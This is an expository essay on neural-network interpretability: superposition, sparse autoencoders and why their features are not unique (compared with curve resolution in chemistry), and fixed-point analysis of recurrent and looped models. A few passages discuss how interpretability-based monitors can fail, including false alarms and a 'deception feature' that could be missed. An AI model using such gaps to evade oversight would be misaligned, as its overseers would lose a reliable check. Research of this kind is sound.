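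Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported in 2013 that many neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys responded to combinations of the task and the objects shown, a property known as mixed selectivity. Hu and colleagues cite the 2013 finding that one could still decode the task variables from the population after leaving out the individually selective neurons. Rigotti's group argued that the mixing is useful, and the alga network shows how. Growth is high with either nutrient alone and low with both, so no weighted sum of the two nutrients can predict it, but a weighted sum that includes a unit responding mainly to the combination can.

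AI researchers then went through much the same sequence. They found units in image classifiers that seemed to detect single objects, and later found units that responded to unrelated things, which they called polysemantic. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published a circuit in which a car detector fed into several neurons that mostly detected dogs, which they interpreted as the network using spare capacity to store cars. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in 2022 by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, developed the idea using small networks that had to compress five features into two units and then recover them. A network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but when each was rare it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Rare features seldom appeared together and interfered, so sparseness removes most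 of the confusion in Thorpe's kind of code.

Mixed selectivity and superposition look alike in a single neuron, but they solve opposite problems. Rigotti's neurons combine a few variables in many ways, so that later cells can read out more than they could from the variables alone. A network in superposition has more features to represent than it has units. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, credit Rigotti and other neuroscientists with finding polysemantic neurons in brains. That fairly describes how the neurons respond, but it doesn't settle why they respond that way.

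Even in an artificial network, polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron that must help predict the next word in four equally common situations, each with its own correct word. If the neuron fires in just one situation, the model can give the correct word all the probability there, but must split it evenly among three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two, the model always splits the probability between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two unrelated meanings, although the model isn't storing anything in superposition.

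### Superposition and entanglement

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, argued that the safety community had renamed a problem that others were already studying. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had written about "entangled" representations in 2012, and a large literature on disentangling them had followed. Casper complained that the 2020 work on polysemantic neurons mentioned this literature only in passing and without a citation, but granted that *Toy Models of Superposition* discussed earlier work much more thoroughly. Casper also disputed the novelty of a 2022 Anthropic method that made neurons in a layer compete with one another, because earlier networks had used such competition. One reader replied that reframing old ideas is valuable in itself.

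Bricken and colleagues gave a better answer eight months later, though they were not replying to Casper. Work on disentanglement usually looks for as many factors as a layer has dimensions, whereas superposition means there are more factors than dimensions. Forcing each dimension to have one meaning would therefore make the network discard features or tangle some of them further. This difference affects the choice of method, because someone who expects one factor per dimension has no use for an overcomplete dictionary.

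Casper briefly mentioned a more damaging precedent. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that the vector for a word with several senses is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for the senses. They described the senses as lying in "superposition" and recovered them by sparse coding, with about 2,000 dictionary directions. Later work on neurons proposed the same explanation and the same method. The early papers cited little of the previous research, so the charge that they renamed existing ideas is fair. It is harder to find a result that suffered, since by 2023 the people building sparse autoencoders were citing Arora.

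### Against simple baselines

The first evaluations favoured sparse autoencoders. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each feature from examples, then had GPT-3.5 use only that description to predict the feature's activations on other text. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. Sparse features scored much higher than neurons, random directions and principal components in early layers, but hardly any higher in the last one. Even so, the scores were modest, and the first five features in one dictionary ranged from −0.11 to 0.57.

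A sparse autoencoder's high score may have little to do with what the model has learned. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that the usual summary scores often failed to distinguish these from trained models. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), who cite this study in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such artefacts to a 2009 brain scan in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. Bricken and colleagues had trained an autoencoder on a model with shuffled weights and could make little sense of the features it found, apart from those for single words. Their result is compatible with Heap's because they read the features one by one, while Heap's team looked at averages.

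Tests on practical tasks were more discouraging. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues compared ways of detecting a concept in text and of steering a model towards it. A difference of means was among the best detectors, and prompting steered the model best. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested them on 113 classification data sets, under conditions that should have suited them, such as few examples or wrong labels, and found no consistent gain over ordinary probes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar trouble detecting harmful requests and cut back its work on the method in March 2025.

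All these tasks come with labels or a named concept, so they don't test whether sparse coding can discover something like the base64 feature. But if the dictionary directions were the model's own units, classifiers built on them should have had some advantage. Ambitions have since narrowed more generally. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team has moved from its long-term plan to decompose models completely towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months, mainly because monitoring current models has become urgent.

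### Back to single neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questioned whether the dictionaries had been necessary. Earlier comparisons had used the output of an MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons themselves, and found that neurons described the model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders did.

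In October 2026 Cammarata, by now at Goodfire, rejected the 2020 interpretation of the circuit in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The theory that the network stores the car in spare capacity requires a later neuron to read it back out of the dog neurons, and Cammarata writes that none does. The last layer of that image classifier had been notoriously hard to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to its design. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of one kind, rather than combining unrelated things.

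Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures seem to have developed in small steps, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations one ignores. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had rated the neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

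Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds the word "John" both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Part of the old disagreement was therefore about definitions. The "John" neuron is still polysemantic in what it detects, and a monitor that used it to detect talk of hacking would raise false alarms on text about the Gospel writer.

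Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the claim on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to a few of its many small subnetworks. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen subnetworks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, another model could also distinguish text on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability was originally meant to anticipate problems in unexpected situations, which is harder than telling a neuron's usual text from random text.

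A sparse description can still be very large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token, a word or piece of one, to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons has a single clear meaning, there are too many for anyone to explain a prediction by reading through them. The populations of neurons that neuroscientists turned to after Barlow may be a more manageable unit.

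A few neurons are enough for some purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which had also outperformed sparse autoencoders. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and using them requires no training and no second network.

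## Separating mixed spectra, and why sparse features are not unique

A sparse autoencoder can closely reproduce a model's activations with the wrong features, because a different set of features might reproduce them just as well. Chemists faced the same problem around 1971, when they tried to work out what a mixture contains from the light it absorbs.

A substance's spectrum lists how strongly it absorbs light at each wavelength. The spectrum of a mixture is the sum of the spectra of the substances in it, each multiplied by its amount. If a chemist measures several mixtures and writes each one as a row of a table *D*, then

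*D* = *CS*

Each row of *C* lists the amounts in one mixture, and each row of *S* is the spectrum of one pure substance. The chemist knows *D* but not *C* or *S*. Training a sparse autoencoder means solving the same equation, with activation vectors as the mixtures, feature activations as the amounts and dictionary directions as the pure spectra.

### Three exact answers

Suppose there are two substances and two wavelengths, and the pure spectra are (3, 1) and (1, 3). The first mixture contains 2 units of the first substance and 1 of the second, so it measures 2 × (3, 1) + 1 × (1, 3) = (7, 5). The second mixture contains 1 unit and 2 units, and measures (5, 7). A chemist who has only these two measurements can explain them in several ways:

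| | Pure spectra | Amounts in mixture 1 | Amounts in mixture 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | (3, 1) and (1, 3) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Purest possible spectra | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 7 and 5 | 5 and 7 |
| Each mixture taken for a pure substance | (7, 5) and (5, 7) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

All three answers fit exactly, and none contains a negative amount or absorption. In general, *CS* = (*CT*)(*T*⁻¹*S*) for any invertible matrix *T*, so every *T* gives another answer. Chemists call this rotational ambiguity. Ruling out negative numbers eliminates most choices of *T*, but usually not all.

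With two substances, the remaining range is easy to find from the share of each spectrum's absorption that falls at the first wavelength. This share is 58% for the first mixture and 42% for the second. A mixture's share must lie between those of the pure spectra, so one pure spectrum has a share between 58% and 100%, and the other has a share between 0% and 42%. Any pair from those ranges fits. The first substance could therefore account for anything from 29% to 100% of the first mixture's absorption, although the true figure is 67%.

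### Reporting the range

William Lawton and Edward Sylvestre solved the two-substance case in 1971 with a method they called self-modelling curve resolution, which gave the limits of all the non-negative solutions instead of picking one. Larger mixtures were much harder. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) recounts that Borgen and Kowalski solved the three-substance case exactly, but chemists found the mathematics so difficult that they cited the solution for 20 years without developing it. The first attempt at four substances came in 2013.

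Most chemists use an algorithm that alternates between solving for the amounts and solving for the spectra, much as Olshausen and Field's does. According to *Unsupervised machine learning for exploratory data analysis in imaging mass spectrometry*, Romà Tauler's version became the most popular partly because users can easily add constraints. It returns a single answer, which can depend on the starting guess. Gillis and Rajkó point out that running such an algorithm from several starting points can reveal that the answer isn't unique, but generally can't find the whole range of possible answers.

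Chemists therefore measure the range separately. *Chromatographic Applications in the Multi-Way Calibration Field* lists it among the figures an analytical report should contain. The difference between the largest and smallest possible amounts of a substance is divided by √12 to give the typical error if the reported answer is in the middle of the range, and by √3 if it is at one end. Both calculations assume that the true amount is equally likely to be anywhere in the range. For the first mixture above, the error would be between 21 and 41 percentage points. A good starting guess can make the actual error much smaller.

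For larger mixtures, the program MCR-BANDS looks for the solutions in which each substance contributes the most or the least it can to the total signal. *Study of Chemical Intermediates by Means of ATR-IR Spectroscopy* applies it to a chemical reaction. The program works for any number of substances, but with three or more, the solutions it finds don't always lie at the edge of the true range.

Environmental scientists had a similar problem with air pollution, where each sample mixes emissions from several sources. In 1994 Pentti Paatero and Unto Tapper published positive matrix factorisation, which also requires non-negative factors but gives less weight to unreliable measurements. Machine learning researchers mostly know the idea from a 1999 paper in *Nature* by Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung, who called it non-negative matrix factorisation and used it to split photographs of faces into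 parts such as eyes and mouths. Lee and Seung cited a 1997 paper by Paatero and Tapper from a chemometrics journal.

### Data that allow only one answer

Enough zeros in the data can make the answer unique. Gillis and Rajkó give an exact rule for two substances. The answer is unique if and only if each substance is missing from some mixture that contains the other, and fails to absorb at some wavelength where the other absorbs. The example has no zeros in its concentrations or its spectra, so its answer isn't unique. Mathematicians have rediscovered the underlying condition several times.

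With more substances, the data may determine only some parts of the answer. Chemists look for a wavelength at which only one substance absorbs, because the signal there is proportional to that substance's amount in each mixture. If the other substances vary independently enough in the mixtures where this one is absent, non-negativity alone determines its amounts, up to a change of units. An earlier version of this rule, published in a chemistry journal, omitted the condition on the other substances. Gillis and Rajkó found a table of twelve numbers that meets the earlier version's conditions but has two different exact answers.

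Machine learning researchers found a closely related condition, which David Donoho and Victoria Stodden called separability. The machine learning researchers asked only whether the whole answer was unique, while chemists also asked which parts they could trust.

Another solution is to measure the mixtures again under a second condition. Suppose the numbers in the example are fluorescence, the light that the mixtures give off under a lamp, and that a second lamp makes the first substance twice as bright but doesn't affect the second. The mixtures now measure (13, 7) and (8, 8). If the pure spectra were (1, 0) and (0, 1), changing the lamp would multiply both mixtures' readings at the first wavelength by the same factor. But the first mixture's reading went from 7 to 13, a factor of 1.86, and the second's from 5 to 8, a factor of 1.6, so that answer is wrong. Only the true spectra fit the readings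 under both lamps, even if negative numbers are allowed.

In 1977 the mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved a general condition for this. Make three tables with one column per substance, listing its amounts, its spectrum and its brightness under each lamp. The *k*-rank of a table is the largest number *k* such that any *k* of its columns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With *R* substances, the answer is unique, apart from the order of the substances and the choice of units, if

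*k*(amounts) + *k*(spectra) + *k*(brightness) ≥ 2*R* + 2

In the example, each *k*-rank is 2, so their sum is 6, the minimum required. If the second lamp had doubled the brightness of both substances, the two brightness columns would have been identical, reducing that *k*-rank to 1 and the sum to 5. The second lamp would then have added no information. Data from a single lamp cannot meet the condition, because the brightness table has a *k*-rank of 1 and the others have at most *R*, so the sum is at most 2*R* + 1.

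Sparse autoencoders learn from a table of activations, inputs by units, which is like a set of spectra measured under a single lamp. Kruskal's condition can't guarantee a unique answer for such a table, so any guarantee has to come from sparsity.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a set of features that was unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Adding some features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller one was incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary directions of a large one. The second autoencoder split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people,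 Germany and words starting with a capital E. Such splits were approximate, since it explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

Optimising for sparsity can select the wrong dictionary. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with one feature for each colour and each shape has six features, and uses two of them to describe a blue square. A dictionary with one feature for each combination has nine, but uses only one at a time. The second is sparser, although the first matches the model's representation.

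This comparison involves dictionaries of different sizes. Similarly, a chemist who assumes three substances will get different spectra from one who assumes two, whether or not each answer is unique. Training dictionaries of the same size, changing only the random starting weights, is a closer test for rotational ambiguity.

Paulo and Belrose (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its best match in another, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with 131,072 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, two autoencoders with 32,768 features each shared 42%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared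 in none of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, and smaller sets on other layers and models. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

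| Model and layer | Features | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 16,384 | 34% | 22% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | 45% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 56% | 1% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 16,384 | 51% | 6% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 65,536 | 32% | 47% |

In a second set of results for layer 7 of GPT-2, 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. These figures look better than Paulo and Belrose's partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test to pass.

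The unstable features also matter less. They fire less often, and removing four times as many of them damaged the reconstruction less than removing stable features did. Their automatic descriptions mention substrings, such as words starting with "Tro", more than three times as often as those of stable features. Longer training reduces the unstable share, but in the main GPT-2 setting it levelled off at about 8% with 10 billion tokens of training.

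Two sparse autoencoders can reconstruct a model's activations almost equally well and still learn mostly different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B that were trained on different amounts of data. The one trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of the features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

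### Stable subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features differ between runs but fill much the same part of the activation space. To see how this could happen, they made artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane, but learned different directions within it each time, and each direction had only about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run.

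Curve resolution also starts from the fact that every possible answer is a rotation of the principal components of the data (*Exploring the effects of Lx-norm penalty terms in multivariate curve resolution methods*, 2019). The principal components determine the space that contains the pure spectra, but not where in that space the spectra lie.

The subspaces narrow down features in language models much less than they narrow down spectra in chemical mixtures, where a spectrum is known to lie on a short line. In GPT-2, the unstable features fill the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equally large sample of stable features.

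Leask, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov cite no work on curve resolution and seem to have rediscovered the ambiguity on their own.

### Making the features agree

Changing how the autoencoder enforces sparsity can make its features more stable. Many recent autoencoders use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. In Gerasimov's tests, 10% of features were unstable with TopK, compared with 0.3% with the original penalty on total activation at similar sparsity. However, the autoencoder with the penalty explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89% for TopK. JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature, gave a better compromise between stability and variance explained. At 90% of the variance explained, 4% of its features were unstable, compared with 12% for TopK.

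Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from separate runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary autoencoder and had far fewer unstable features. The drawback is having to train several autoencoders to get one.

In 2025 Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal sparse autoencoders, which tie each dictionary direction to averages of data points. They found the method more stable on image models, but Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstructions with it on text.

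The mixture example shows that a stable answer can still be wrong. If each pure spectrum must be an average of measured ones, the only exact answer is (7, 5) and (5, 7). A chemist would get this answer every time, but it would be wrong because neither mixture was pure. It is also the sparsest of the three answers in the table. Anchoring features to data works well if some inputs contain one feature almost alone, which is close to what chemists require when looking for pure regions.

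### When sparsity guarantees a unique answer

Sparsity is an advantage over basic curve resolution, which assumes only that nothing is negative, although chemists have also tried adding norm penalties to curve resolution. Sharkey and colleagues list the weak theoretical basis of decomposition methods as an open problem in interpretability, but mathematicians have proved that some sparse dictionaries are unique.

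Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a broad version in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Suppose that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most *K* features from a dictionary of *M*. The theorem has two main conditions:

- Any 2*K* directions in the dictionary are linearly independent, with some margin, so that two different sparse descriptions can't give the same vector.
- The inputs include every combination of *K* features, in sufficiently varied proportions.

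No other dictionary of the same size that meets the first condition can then describe the data exactly with at most *K* features per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2*K* features for some inputs. The first condition requires the dictionary to have a *k*-rank of at least 2*K*, and Kruskal's theorem also depends on *k*-rank.

Both earlier failures break these conditions. Gerasimov's 20 artificial features lie in a plane, where any three directions are linearly dependent, so they fail the first condition. Leask's coloured shapes fail the second, because no shape is both red and blue. Real text can't meet the second condition either, because an autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at a time, has more than 10^180 possible combinations, too many for any dataset to include.

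Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for approximate reconstructions and dictionaries that are too small. It requires, among other things, that any two features sometimes occur apart and that the autoencoder uses the right level of sparsity. Under these conditions, larger dictionaries should keep the common features in smaller dictionaries and add rarer features.

They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Some general features disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that a core of features doesn't depend on dictionary size,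 at least in embedding models, although about 30% of the features did not persist.

The theorems also assume that training finds a dictionary close to the best one. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to the many local optima where training can get stuck. But in the chemists' example, the competing answers fit equally well, so better optimisation wouldn't help. Ghosh and colleagues separate these two causes in a theorem showing that, given enough data, features will agree if training succeeds and the best dictionary is unique, though they assume uniqueness rather than prove it.

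### A range for each feature

Gerasimov's estimate of how often each feature reappears across training runs seems to be the closest equivalent in AI research to the chemists' range. Researchers can use it to identify features they shouldn't rely on. It also passed a test that the usual summary scores often fail, because the share of stable features collapsed on a GPT-2 with random weights. But the estimate doesn't measure how far a feature's direction could move, or how much its activation on a given input could change, without making the reconstruction worse. Repeated runs find only the solutions that training happens to reach, which is the limitation Gillis and Rajkó describe in chemistry.

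Chemists found it hard to calculate the full range for four substances, so calculating it for thousands of features isn't feasible. A version of MCR-BANDS that handles one feature at a time looks more practical. A researcher could retrain the dictionary to make a chosen feature contribute as much as possible, then as little as possible, while keeping the reconstruction error and sparsity within set limits. If a deception feature's contribution could shrink to almost nothing within those limits, the feature's absence from an ordinary autoencoder would be poor evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

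## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

Curve resolution and sparse autoencoders break activation vectors into parts, but they don't describe how one vector turns into the next, which is most of what needs explaining in a recurrent network. The network's units feed back into one another, so its activations keep changing between inputs, and it can hold information over time. Neuroscientists often train recurrent networks as models of the brain because brains also have a lot of feedback.

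Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, described a general way to find out how a trained recurrent network does its task. They treated all the network's activations as a single moving point and looked for the places where the point stops or nearly stops.

### Finding where the state stops

The activations of all *N* units form a vector **x**, the network's state, and a rule **F** gives its velocity at every point. In Sussillo and Barak's networks the rule for unit *i* is

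d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *F*ᵢ(**x**) = −*x*ᵢ + Σⱼ *J*ᵢⱼ tanh(*x*ⱼ) + input

where *J*ᵢⱼ is the weight from unit *j* to unit *i*, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. A fixed point is a state where the velocity is zero. Some fixed points are attractors, which pull in every nearby state, and one can find these by letting the network run until it settles. Others are saddles, which pull the state in from most directions but push it away along a few. A running network slides off a saddle, so Sussillo and Barak searched for the minimum of a different quantity, half the squared speed:

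*q*(**x**) = ½ |**F**(**x**)|²

A recurrent network's speed, the rate at which its state changes, is zero at every fixed point, whether stable or not. The search for fixed points started from many states that the network passes through while doing its task. It also finds slow points, where the speed is small but not zero.

Near a fixed point, the network behaves almost like a linear system. A small displacement **d** changes at the rate *M***d**, where *M* is the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of **F**:

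*M*ᵢⱼ = −1 (only if *i* = *j*) + *J*ᵢⱼ (1 − tanh²(*x*ⱼ))

A displacement along an eigenvector of *M* keeps its direction and scales as e^(λ*t*), where λ is the eigenvalue. It decays if λ is negative, stays constant if λ is zero and grows if λ is positive. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state rotate.

A single unit with a weight of 2 onto itself and no input obeys d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + 2 tanh(*x*). It has three fixed points:

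| Fixed point | Eigenvalue | Size of a 0.01 displacement after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|
| −1.92 | −0.83 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.027 |
| 1.92 | −0.83 | 0.004 |

This unit can store one bit, as a state of −1.92 or 1.92. If the unit runs from a state of 0.3, its state rises to 1.92, but minimising *q* from the same starting point leads to 0, the boundary between the two stored states.

A constant input moves the fixed points, and the lower two meet and vanish when it exceeds 0.53. With an input of 0.6, a unit at −1.92 rises at an initial speed of 0.6, slows to 0.07 near −0.88, then speeds up again. If the input stops after the state has passed 0, the unit settles at 1.92 and the bit has flipped. While the input is on, *q* has a local minimum near −0.88, although there is no fixed point there. Sussillo and Barak call such a point a ghost, and they analysed ghosts and other slow points in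 the same way as fixed points.

### Eight memories in a thousand units

Their main example was a network of 1,000 units that had to store three bits. Each bit had its own input, which occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse while ignoring the other two inputs. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three bits. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The rest were saddles with one unstable direction, and the states on either side of a saddle moved toward different memories.

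To check that the network used the saddles, Sussillo and Barak gradually increased the size of one pulse. With each increase the state came closer to a saddle before falling back, until a pulse was large enough to carry it past the saddle to the new memory. Nobody had designed the network to use saddles. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them.

A second network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses. This requires storing two continuous values, which the network did on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. Only two points on the sheet were exactly fixed. Elsewhere on the sheet the state drifted, but far too slowly to matter for the task. A search for exact fixed points alone would have missed most of the mechanism.

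### Selecting an input without blocking the other

*Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013) used the method to explain how monkeys made a choice. Two macaques watched moving coloured dots. A cue told them whether to judge the dots' direction of motion or their colour, and they answered by looking at one of two targets. The team recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons in and near the frontal eye field, a part of the prefrontal cortex that helps control eye movements.

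Individual neurons responded to mixtures of motion, colour, context and choice, so the team analysed the population as a whole. Irrelevant motion signals reached this area in both monkeys, and irrelevant colour signals reached it in one, while the colour results from the other monkey were unclear. These findings contradict a common theory that the brain filters out irrelevant input before it reaches the area. Strong but irrelevant motion shifted the population's activity more than moderate, relevant motion did, yet it hardly affected the choice.

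The team then trained a recurrent network on a similar task. In each context, its fixed points formed a line with an attractor at either end, one for each choice. One eigenvalue was close to zero along the line, so the state stayed wherever the evidence had pushed it. Motion and colour pulses both pushed the state along this line at first, but the state settled differently afterwards.

A state of two numbers is enough to show how this works. Let *x*₁ be the position along the line and *x*₂ the position along a second direction. The value of *x*₂ always decays, so d*x*₂/d*t* = −*x*₂. In the motion context d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₂, and in the colour context d*x*₁/d*t* = −*x*₂.

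| Pulse | *x*₁ right after the pulse | *x*₁ after settling, motion context | *x*₁ after settling, colour context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Colour (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The settling doubles the effect of the relevant pulse and cancels that of the irrelevant one. The result is the sum of the pulse's components, weighted by (1, 1) in the motion context or (1, −1) in the colour context. Mante and colleagues call these weights the selection vector. In Haufe's terms, the selection vector is a filter and the direction of the line is a pattern. Here too, someone who looked only at the pattern would misjudge which inputs matter.

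The network matched the recordings in most respects, but its response to the dots lasted as long as the dots did, while the monkeys' response faded earlier. It also shows only one way the cortex could do the task. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (2024), Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani fitted models directly to the recordings and found two mechanisms that worked equally well. Context changes the recurrent dynamics in the first and slightly changes the inputs in the second. The second mechanism is closer to the theory that the 2013 study argued against.

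### Keeping score of a review

Sussillo, who was working at Google Brain by 2019, brought the method from neuroscience to language processing. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four kinds of recurrent network to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using Yelp reviews, IMDB film reviews and sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

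About 500 approximate fixed points were found for each kind of network, spread along a line. Words such as "amazing" moved the network's state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. The state's position along the line was therefore a running total of the review's sentiment.

These networks advance one word at a time, so each step multiplies a displacement along an eigenvector by its eigenvalue λ, and the boundary between decay and growth is |λ| = 1 instead of 0. Memory along that direction lasts about 1/|ln|λ|| words. In the network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction lasted about 1,000 words (λ ≈ 0.999) and the next two lasted about 100 (λ ≈ 0.99). The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end the slowest direction retains 84% of the first word's effect, while a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.99 retains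 17%.

A running score ignores word order, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues recognised that it couldn't explain how a network handles "not bad". Word order seems to matter little for these tasks, since a simple classifier that only counts words scored 93.4% on Yelp, against 95.8% for the best network, and beat all four networks on IMDB. A sequel, *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), looked for the mechanism that handles such phrases. In an artificial task where "extremely" strengthened the next word and "not" reversed the next four, it found the same line, plus faster-decaying directions that accounted for how long each modifier's effect lasted.

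The linearised network explains the mechanism but isn't accurate enough to replace the real network. The linear approximation at the nearest fixed point had an error of about 10% for a single step, but the errors built up over a review, and the linearised network classified much worse than the real one.

### The trouble with transformers

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have adopted little of this work. Hu and colleagues mention Sussillo and Barak's approach as suited to "recurrent or temporally extended computation", and *Chaos in reason* (2026) still calls the application of dynamical systems theory to modern networks "relatively unexplored".

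Language models are transformers, which have no recurrent state within a single pass. Information goes through each layer once, and each layer has its own weights, so layer 8 may change a state that layer 7 leaves unchanged. One can still treat depth as time, but Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that the pass ends after between 6 and about 100 layers, which is too few to say much about where a state eventually settles.

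*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) calculated Jacobians for single layers and found that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs. It concluded that trained transformers send information through rotating directions at every depth. The percentage is weak evidence for this, because about 99% of the eigenvalues would be complex in a random matrix the size of Llama 3.1 8B's Jacobians.

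### Models that loop their layers

The technical reason doesn't apply to looped transformers, which pass their state through the same layers repeatedly before producing each word. The idea dates from 2018, and larger looped language models, such as Huginn and Ouro, appeared in 2025. Looped transformers suit the method better than many recurrent networks do because most of them feed in the same prompt on every loop, so the rule that updates the state stays the same for a given prompt.

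Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models for up to 128 loops on school mathematics problems. In three of them, each layer in the loop quickly reached its own fixed point, so the state followed the same closed path on every loop. The fourth, Ouro, doesn't feed the prompt back in, and its state kept drifting.

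They explained part of this with eigenvalues. Without its non-linear part, each loop multiplies the state by a matrix *A* and adds a term from the prompt. If *A* is the number 0.5 and the prompt adds 1, the state settles at 2, but if *A* is 1, the state grows by 1 on every loop. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) had used the same analysis to design stable models. Blayney and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in *A*. With *A* at 1, predictions got worse once the model looped more often than in training, while the stable models' predictions held up. This is better evidence than the comparison of the four large models, which differ in many other ways.

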